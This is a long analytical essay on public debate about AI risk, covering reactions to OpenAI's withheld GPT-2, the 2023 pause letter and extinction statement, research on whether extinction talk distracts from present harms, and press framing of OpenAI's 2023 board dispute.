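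The magazine also ran a reply by Eric Zelikman, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. Zelikman argued that people can learn to distrust photographs because they mostly use them to support what someone has said or written, but that distrusting written language itself would be much harder. Easily generated text, he warned, could fake public support for anything. He also called for laws because he thought voluntary restraint was too weak, since some organisation will eventually do whatever is legal and profitable. That October, Lawfare praised OpenAI's process but wanted future labs to consider risks beyond deliberate misuse and bias.

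In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated that copying the withheld model would cost about $100,000, allowing for trial and error. That cost would stop small organisations, which might have helped to build defences, but not a foreign government running a disinformation campaign. However, the delay gave everyone a couple of months to prepare. When asked whether OpenAI should release the model, Howard answered, "Frankly, I don't know."

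Howard's view was probably the most qualified one published that week. But the line Zelikman quoted from The Verge's coverage was Howard's warning that the technology could fill the web with prose that "would drown out all other speech". Howard meant both statements, but the alarming one was easier to quote.

Qualified views don't seem to have attracted much hostility for being qualified. Zhang and Zelikman disagreed politely, and Zelikman thanked Zhang for comments on the reply. Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, came closest to attacking moderation when he told Axios that the partial release "feels like a worst-of-both-worlds compromise". But his objection was the practical one that the compromise slowed researchers down without making anyone safer in the long run. Bowman had also commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement, so he was unlikely to be an outright enemy of the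 lab.

Several critics accepted OpenAI's caution but questioned how it publicised the decision. One researcher whom Shevlane quotes thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but had explained itself badly, and to the wrong audience, the media. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which released its own model, Grover, in stages. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

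### How promises and threats both attract attention

Sociologists of technology have studied why claims about the future are so influential before anyone can check them. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations give a technology momentum, especially before there is a product, when its usefulness is unproven and it still needs investment. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, treat promises as a way of attracting money and allies.

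Harro van Lente, one of Borup's co-authors, has described how a promise then becomes a requirement. Suppose a lab announces that its method will soon produce machines that write. Investors put money in, students choose the subject and rival labs start similar projects so as not to fall behind. They all now need the promise to come true, so the lab has to keep producing results that make it look likely. If it can't, it loses its funding and allies. Nik Brown describes biotechnology as passing through such "cycles of hype and disappointment".

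Threats can attract attention in the same way. Selin (2006) found that nanotechnology had been full of "futuristic promises and threats" from the start, including the fear that self-copying machines would turn the world into grey goo. People who fear this outcome and people who want to invest in the machines both believe the machines will work.

The angriest reaction to GPT-2 came from inside the field, partly because AI researchers had been through "AI winters", periods when inflated promises failed and funding fell. One researcher quoted by Shevlane compared overstating what AI can do to running up credit card debt that the whole industry would have to repay. Shevlane found that most researchers had informally settled on playing down the pace of progress in public. OpenAI's warning broke with that practice, and colleagues who depended on public trust in AI expected to suffer the consequences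 too.

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that takes the seller's claims at face value. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, credits Vinsel with the word and connects it to the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta. Meta benefits when investors believe that its advertising can make people buy almost anything, so a critic who attacks it for controlling minds has accepted the sales pitch and objected only to the consequences. Vice later applied the idea to talk of AI doom in a podcast with Vinsel. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's further complaint that academics who deplore the harms of technology often study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet, neglecting older ones that are hurting people now.

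Criti-hype is a useful idea, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular warning is wrong. A critic who repeats a claim is spreading hype only if the claim is inflated, and it may take years to find out whether it is. OpenAI was both the seller and the critic of GPT-2, so the suspicion was reasonable. But Howard hadn't relied on the lab's word, having helped to develop some of the methods behind such models and warned about their misuse before GPT-2 appeared.

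The press coverage left little room for a view such as "useful but limited". The Next Web suggested that the headline should have been "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator." Lipton collected headlines including one from *The Guardian* about a coming "robot apocalypse" and one from *Wired* calling the model too dangerous to make public. He blamed the economics of news, saying that journalists under pressure to publish more turn to the blogs of famous labs because readers will click on almost anything about AI.

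Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, called the "too dangerous" language overwrought but also thought GPT-2 a huge advance on earlier text generators. Her mixed view would not have made a striking headline for either side. Even people who understood the problem were drawn to the stronger claim. Zelikman, under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", argued that announcing a delay until better laws were in place would sound like a threat. Zelikman preferred a flat refusal to release the model because it had more emotional force, although a delay was closer to what the argument supported.

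### Whether the warning was marketing

People who call a firm's warnings marketing can mean that the warnings benefit the firm, that the firm issues them for that reason, or that the warnings are false. These claims are often treated as the same, but the evidence on GPT-2 is different for each.

The benefit to OpenAI is the easiest to show. The announcement made a small lab famous in the year when, as Shevlane notes, it was moving away from non-profit status and raising capital. It also drew a backlash. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the staff had expected a bad reaction and "weren't naive about how badly this would pan out". The backlash doesn't prove that OpenAI lost overall, because a firm might be willing to annoy academics to impress investors.

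The interviews suggest that OpenAI's staff had several motives. They had been generating fake news stories with the model and were alarmed by how good they were, and people had told them not to release it before the American midterm elections of 2018. They also wanted to break symbolically with the habit of releasing everything, so that better rules would exist by the time models became more dangerous. And when a Google blog post mentioned generating long, realistic articles, they wanted to shape the discussion before Google did. That last motive involved publicity, but for a way of handling research, and OpenAI had no commercial product until 2020. People tend to describe their own past motives kindly, so the older documents are better evidence. In a 2018 report, OpenAI staff and academics had already asked whether labs should delay some publications for security reasons, and in its charter,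 from the same year, OpenAI said that it expected to publish less. The lab therefore didn't invent its rationale to promote GPT-2, though it could still have exaggerated the danger of this particular model.

OpenAI was right that people would find GPT-2's text convincing. In one test it reported in August, 72% of a group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI was also right that others could reproduce the model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a version from Brown University in *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. Another developer trained a model of the same size but decided not to release it, explaining in *Addendum* that it was weaker than hoped and that releasing it would undermine the point the developer wanted to make. The large-scale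 misuse OpenAI warned about had not happened by November. OpenAI had said only that it could happen, which made the warning more honest but also very hard to refute.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, separates these questions more carefully than most critics do. In a 2023 essay for Undark about AI leaders who had warned of extinction, Calo wrote that "Doomsaying is great marketing", because a technology that could end humanity must be worth buying. The essay also touches on the charge that companies want safety rules that suit them. But Calo thought that most of the people warning were sincere, and argued separately that the risk was low. OpenAI's 2019 announcement thanks Calo for comments on a draft, so Calo had seen an early warning being prepared and still didn't conclude that such warnings were cynical.

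One way to test a firm's sincerity is to look for acts that a firm interested only in sales would avoid. Withholding GPT-2 doesn't pass this test, because OpenAI wasn't selling the model and the decision mostly disadvantaged researchers, who couldn't use it. The release of its successor, GPT-3, doesn't settle the question either. Shevlane recounts that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without fanfare in May 2020, and announced in June that customers would use the model through the company's own servers. This let OpenAI watch for misuse and cut off anyone who broke its rules, but it also let OpenAI charge for access. Because the arrangement served both safety and profit, choosing it doesn't reveal the company's motive.

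A cancelled release would be better evidence that a company's safety concerns are sincere. If a company that sells access to its models shelved a new one just before launch because it failed internal safety tests, the company would lose sales, though how many would depend on how soon a replacement was ready. The evidence would also be stronger if the problem made the model look bad. In 2019 OpenAI said, in effect, that its model wrote too well, which made the model sound impressive, but few companies would choose to advertise a model that deceives its users. Even so, a purely commercial firm might also cancel a deceptive model, since customers don't want software that deceives them.

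## The open letters of 2023: how people worried about AI split in two

In 2019 the warning about GPT-2 came from one lab, and the debate that followed was mostly about that lab. In the spring of 2023 thousands of people signed warnings about AI, and some of the sharpest criticism of those warnings came from researchers who were also worried about AI.

### Three texts in ten weeks

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. Nine days later, four researchers whose work the letter had cited replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*.

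| Text | Main demand | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 22 March | Labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments should step in if they don't | Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, in time, more than 31,000 others |
| *Stochastic Parrots* reply, 31 March | Regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell |
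| Extinction statement, 30 May | The world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | More than 350 people at first, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |

The pause letter was narrower than its title suggests, covering only the largest training runs. Labs would spend the six months agreeing on safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter also called for new regulators, watermarks to identify machine-made media, tracking of large computing clusters and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Its questions near the start raised propaganda and lost jobs, then "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. People would soon treat these concerns as rivals.

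The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff had written the letter after consulting experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and that not everyone who signed agreed with all of it. In interviews published by Communications of the ACM, some signatories said they wanted to hurry slow-moving regulators. Many also thought the public had a distorted picture of AI, as either an existential threat or a miraculous solution to everything. Their view was qualified, but the letter they signed became famous for presenting AI as an existential threat.

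The four researchers who replied had a particular reason to be annoyed, because the pause letter cited their own 2021 paper to support its opening claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. They thought the intelligence was an illusion. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that language models string words together without understanding them. Google had pushed two of the four, Gebru and Mitchell, out after a dispute over the paper.

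Even so, Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as supporting "a number of recommendations" in the letter, including watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021. They objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. The letter and the reply both reject the idea that a few technology executives should decide what gets built, but they disagree about what is dangerous. The letter warns of digital minds that their creators can't control. The reply, as quoted in Information Age's *A strange ideology is behind the AI pause*, accuses companies of "rapidly centralising power and increasing social inequities".

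Critics also questioned the institute's motives. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." On the day of the reply, the institute said it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and damage to labour, and had supported rules against them. It conceded that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive.

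Eliezer Yudkowsky made the opposite criticism in an article for *Time* at the end of March, explaining that he hadn't signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and said that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. But he thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing and said he respected the people who had signed.

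People enthusiastic about AI disliked the letter too. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the pause "ill-advised" and complained that "doomsayers" were better than optimists at shaping the story of AI.

The pause letter drew criticism from several sides, but its critics mostly thought it was wrong, and for incompatible reasons. Yudkowsky comes closest to the pattern that moderates complain about, because he objected that the letter asked for too little, but he was hardly hostile to the people calling for the pause.

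The Center for AI Safety avoided most of these disputes by leaving policy out of its 22-word statement, so someone who wanted a ban and someone who wanted more research could both sign it. A few signatories crossed the supposed divide, including Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later helped to write the four-narrative scheme, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harms people were already suffering.

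The sentence people signed didn't include that qualification, which made little difference to the argument. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* opened with industry leaders warning about a technology they were building. Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender answered in Scientific American that the real threats were wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers.

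### The distraction argument

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, summed up the main complaint about the pause letter. She said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

The best argument that warnings about extinction distract from present harms is that legislatures can pass only so many technology laws in a session and foundations have fixed budgets. AI executives have far more influence over both than the people most exposed to present harms, such as a man arrested because of a faulty face match. Executives also risk little by discussing a danger from systems that don't exist yet. If extinction takes over the agenda, companies can appear responsible while their current products escape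 scrutiny, even if everyone involved is sincere.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in premises. They attribute four effects to talk of existential risk:

- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future
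- it leads politicians to legislate for future systems

A further premise is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of these premises. They think it more likely that ChatGPT led to both the investment and the fear of extinction than that the fear led to the investment. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy while playing down the risks. Politicians were still acting on present problems. California passed laws on deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased and toxic material from training data might help people now but do nothing about extinction.

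They also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches and the funding of ethics organisations, held steady or grew while fear of extinction spread. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because interest in everything to do with AI was growing. Suppose funding for work on present harms rises from $10 million to $15 million while the total for all work on AI's risks rises from $20 million to $80 million. The share going to present harms has then dropped from half to less than a fifth, even though the amount has grown. A rising trend can't show whether funders were distracted, because that depends on where the other money would have gone.

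The Future of Life Institute has made one of its critics' points for them. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), it credited its letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", and listed congressional hearings and a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law among the events that followed. If open letters can move legislators like this, the subject of the letter matters. (One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the institute. That is a reason to check the paper's arguments rather than to reject them.)

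Huw Price, a philosopher who used to help run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives a different reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which responds to a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. NASA aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, which could kill seven people. Commercial aviation has a serious accident roughly once in ten million flights, and Price treats even that as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. On this view, *Nature* needed to be extraordinarily confident to dismiss the danger, and it lacked the expertise to justify that confidence.

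Price's principle explains why someone should work on preventing extinction, but not how to divide a budget between that and preventing wrongful arrests. It also assumes that the probability of extinction is "very far from tiny", which people who regard the scenario as science fiction won't accept, so the argument about distraction becomes an argument about forecasts again.

Another response is that the two kinds of risk aren't really separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, argues that the political and social harms of existing systems could make other existential risks worse. The pause letter cited this paper alongside *Stochastic Parrots*, but its argument played little part in the quarrel that followed.

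### An experimental test

One version of the distraction argument is that individuals who read about extinction will worry less about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

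Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about catastrophic risks, another's were about immediate harms and the third's were about benefits. A control group saw none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content rather than tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later studies also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

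The table shows how much reading about catastrophe changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing 69 hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
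| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. In Study 1, reading about catastrophe made people more concerned about immediate harms as well. Across all groups in Study 3, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate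 harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the individual version of the argument, at least over the few minutes such a survey takes. Years of coverage might have a different effect. Participants can also rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats the result as leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Testing that would take grant records, legislative calendars and some way to estimate what funders and politicians would have done otherwise. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

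### How far apart the researchers are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the split by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442.

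They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number it matched from both lists. A score of 1 meant the paper was purely about safety, 0 meant it was purely about ethics, and anything in between meant it was mixed. They scored authors the same way by pooling their papers. Then they drew a network in which each dot is an author with at least two papers and lines join coauthors.

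The paper's headline figure is homophily, the share of collaborations between two people from the same field. It was 83.1%, compared with about half if authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field. The paper describes these same-field collaborations as taking place between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

The same paper's count of authors doesn't fit that description. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed. It would be odd for so few links to involve the largest group, and the other percentages suggest an explanation. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their own field. Suppose there are 1,000 links, with 469 between two safety researchers, 362 between two ethics researchers and 169 across the divide. This gives all three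 of the published percentages:

- overall: (469 + 362) / 1,000 = 83.1%
- safety: 469 / (469 + 169) = 73.5%
- ethics: 362 / (362 + 169) = 68.2%

Under the paper's definition of homophily, the three figures agree only if the calculation left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one of the two fields. The 83.1% therefore describes a network in which no author is counted as mixed.

The 51% figure isn't reliable either, because a single stray keyword can cause an author to be classed as mixed. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could appear in a study of biased hiring software, and the ethics list includes "transparency", which could appear in almost any paper. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords flagged 41.3% of the papers they should have passed over, and the ethics keywords flagged 56% of theirs. The language model was meant to correct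 these errors, and its results agreed well with those of human checkers, but it was used only to determine whether a paper belonged in the study, while the paper's side was still assigned by keyword.

Labelling authors by their papers also raises measured homophily, because a paper's keywords count towards the labels of everyone who co-wrote it. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, which removes this link between co-authors' labels and makes the real network look more divided by comparison. Shuffling the papers' labels and then relabelling the authors would be a fairer test.

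The other much-quoted finding, in the paper's abstract, is that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the table behind it counts authors, not papers. Chains of co-authors link safety researchers to ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration arises because a few academics have a great many co-authors, so it is very weak evidence that the links between safety and ethics are especially fragile.

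The measure of distance is more informative. A chain of co-authors connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random, so the two groups are further apart than chance would predict. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, which means an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected at that distance to a random safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. By seven steps, the separation between the two groups is no longer statistically significant.

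The two fields seem to publish separately, as might be expected of groups with different training and conferences. Only 9.5% of the papers matched keywords from both lists. But co-authorship can't show whether people dislike each other, and many academics never write with people in neighbouring departments.

### Attempts to bring the two together

Bristow and colleagues tried to describe the quarrel fairly enough that both sides would recognise themselves. In their account, ethics researchers complain that safety researchers have dismissed their concerns as "pet issues" and won influence in government through wealthy backers. Safety researchers complain that they get insults instead of arguments, and that colleagues punish them for raising concerns in good faith. Bristow and colleagues also find that both sides distrust technology companies and support many of the same policies, and they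 ask people to say publicly when they agree with the other side.

It takes a position on some questions, and suggests that the divide can be bridged only with "certain reasonable concessions". For example, some ethics researchers want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

The documented responses are to the idea of bridging rather than to this paper in particular. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some people reject the suggestion that both sides have something of value, though they believe most people accept it. Emily Bender had already called talk of a "schism" ahistorical in the title of an essay. Attacks on the search for common ground would be good evidence that moderates draw hostility for being moderate. But Bristow and colleagues withhold the references for these critics, along with the names of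 everyone who commented on their drafts, because of "the sensitivity of the topic". This suggests that they expected trouble for someone, and it prevents anyone from checking who the critics were or whether they came from both camps.

Other attempts at a joint position drew more cooperation than the quarrel over the letters would suggest. In June 2023, members of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, circulated a statement on AI harms. Its signatories welcomed "the growing calls" for AI that protects the public, and pointed out that their research had long anticipated the harms. Gebru and researchers at Google DeepMind signed it, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared it, adding that a working group she belonged to believed present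 harms and uncertain future risks both deserve urgent attention.

That October the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for three American policies to address both current and future harms. Civil-society groups also moved towards addressing both, with conditions. In Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute asked the US government's new AI Safety Institute to define safety broadly, so that newer concerns wouldn't overshadow well-known harms, but didn't ask the government to abandon the institute. In a 2025 position paper, the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch took long-term risks seriously but refused to make human-level AI the only focus.

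Agreement on policy doesn't settle who gets to speak for people worried about AI. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* describes an open letter, which Gebru also signed, complaining that technology executives and their publicists had defined media coverage of the risks for too long. A safety researcher could accept every policy Gebru wants and still be the one journalists call. Roytburg and Miller point out that even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tends to sort safety and ethics papers into separate tracks, though its conference exists partly to bring the two fields together.

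## OpenAI's board dispute in November 2023: how the press came to report two sides

In the spring of 2023, most people on both sides of the argument over the open letters were worried about AI. By the end of the year, many journalists were describing a fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted to speed up its development. This account spread quickly in November, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reporters had to explain the decision before anyone involved had explained it.

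### Why the board dismissed Altman

OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a profit-making company, and its directors were supposed to supervise the company on behalf of humanity rather than investors. On Friday 17 November, four of them removed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. In the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published, they wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no examples. Their later memo to staff, which Deccan Herald (2023) reported, also cited no specific incidents.

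Altman's dismissal lasted four days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board, while D'Angelo kept his.

People who knew the board's reasons soon denied that it had been trying to slow AI down. Emmett Shear, whom the directors hired as interim chief executive, had asked about their reasons before accepting. On 20 November he wrote that "the board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" (Shear, 2023). In December Toner told *The Wall Street Journal* that the problem was a lack of trust, according to The Decoder (*The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*). Fortune (2023) quoted a post in which she denied that the directors had been "motivated by a desire to slow down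 OpenAI's work".

The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion in March 2024, after conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released, the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

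None of these sources was neutral. Shear had to win over a rebellious staff, Toner was answering people who blamed her for nearly destroying the company, and a committee of the new board had hired WilmerHale. Fortune (2024) pointed out that OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. But the three sources agreed on the main point despite their different interests.

Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later supplied some of the missing detail. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo about a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Mira Murati,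 the former technology chief, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". Altman rejected this account. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him blaming "misunderstandings" and denying that he tried to deceive the board.

Safety mattered to the dispute, but less directly than most early reports suggested. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Fortune (2024) reported Toner's account that the dispute reached a crisis after she co-wrote a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. Fortune (2025) quoted Sutskever as doubting that Altman should "have the finger on the button" for artificial general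 intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things as well as people can.

Even a director who cared only about the company's finances would want a truthful chief executive, but a director who thinks AI could end the world has an especially strong reason to want one. The evidence therefore supports the explanation that the dispute was about candour, and that some directors' views on safety made it more urgent for them. It doesn't support the simpler story that people who feared AI dismissed Altman for moving too fast.

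### How a dispute over candour became a battle of two camps

The simpler story appeared within a day. On 18 November, Fortune (2023) reported that the cause was unclear, but that one early theory involved a strain that overlapped with a schism between "accelerationists" and "doomers". On 19 November, Lichtenberg (2023) acknowledged in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that the reasons weren't public, then traced the tension between the two camps to OpenAI's founding structure.

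The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*, from the same weekend, called the events "the most dramatic manifestation yet of a wider divide in Silicon Valley", between "doomers" and "boomers". By 20 November, The Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War* had repeated this interpretation for readers in South Korea.

The two-sided account had some basis. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* cites a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed source, that Altman and the board had disagreed about safety, commercialisation and speed. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much AI safety work. Employees also accused the directors of saying that the company's destruction would be "consistent with the mission",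 which sounded like something a doomer would say. Toner later said she had been responding to intimidation by an OpenAI lawyer.

However, the people involved didn't fit the two roles well. Altman, the supposed accelerationist, had signed the extinction statement in May and asked Congress to regulate AI. The Economist conceded that he "seemed to have sympathy with both groups". Shear, whom the supposed doomers chose to replace Altman, said he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for "commercializing our awesome models". Lichtenberg put Musk at the head of the doomers, although Musk was building a rival AI company.

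Some publications offered other explanations at the time. The Economist itself noticed that the camps divided along commercial lines, with many doomers at well-funded firms that kept their models private and many boomers at firms using open-source models to catch up. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* presented the dispute as a victory of money over a non-profit's mission. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared OpenAI with FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been effective altruism's most famous donor, but admitted that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed.

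Crikey observed at the time that analysts, with so little information about the dismissal, had "defaulted to context" and forced the story into the fight between optimists and doomers. Most of the articles did include a one-sentence acknowledgement that nobody knew the cause, but it was outweighed by a dozen paragraphs about a war of ideas.

Publications also continued to give this explanation after the denials. On 30 November, Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) reviewed several theories, including a rumoured research breakthrough, then presented the dispute as a small example of the conflict between "two schools of thought". The Asia Business Daily's *Former OpenAI Director*, a report on Toner's December interview, described trust as only the apparent reason and differences over safety and speed as the underlying one. The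 same month, The Free Press called the dispute "an ideological contest between two competing visions of the future".

An article in *The Scotsman* on 22 November, which the University of Edinburgh republished as *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, objected to the division into two sides, although its headline used it. The article said AGI was nowhere near, called existential risk a distraction, and argued that regulators should concentrate on present harms such as bias and the treatment of gig workers.

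### "Doomer", "decel" and the accelerationists

While the directors stayed silent, investors and founders were explaining the dismissal on X. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that "If this is really some EA [effective altruism], decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" without a similar qualification.

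Others were already sure of the board's motives. As Lichtenberg recounts, Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and shared a thread in which another founder told "Doomer people" that everyone was ready to throw them out of "polite sane person company". Someone posting as Beff Jezos replied, "This was always their plan", and advised followers to choose boards that were "e/acc-friendly". These posts gave reporters vivid evidence of a conflict between two camps, but only one camp was posting, and its members knew no more about the board's reasons than anyone else.

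The name "effective accelerationism" is a play on "effective altruism". The movement developed online in 2022, and many supporters added "e/acc" to their account names. Lichtenberg traces its ideas to the British philosopher Nick Land, and says its central belief is that innovation and capitalism should be pushed as far as possible, even if this makes society less stable. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified the person behind the Beff Jezos account as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who was starting an AI hardware company.

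"Doomer" is older than the AI debate. In the 2000s it was a name for people on internet forums who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation. Accelerationists coined "decel", short for "decelerationist", which suits an insult because it rhymes with "incel", a term for men who resent women for rejecting them. "Doomer" refers to a person's forecast and "decel" to the policy they support, so Altman, who had warned of extinction but kept building AI, could be called a doomer but not a decel.

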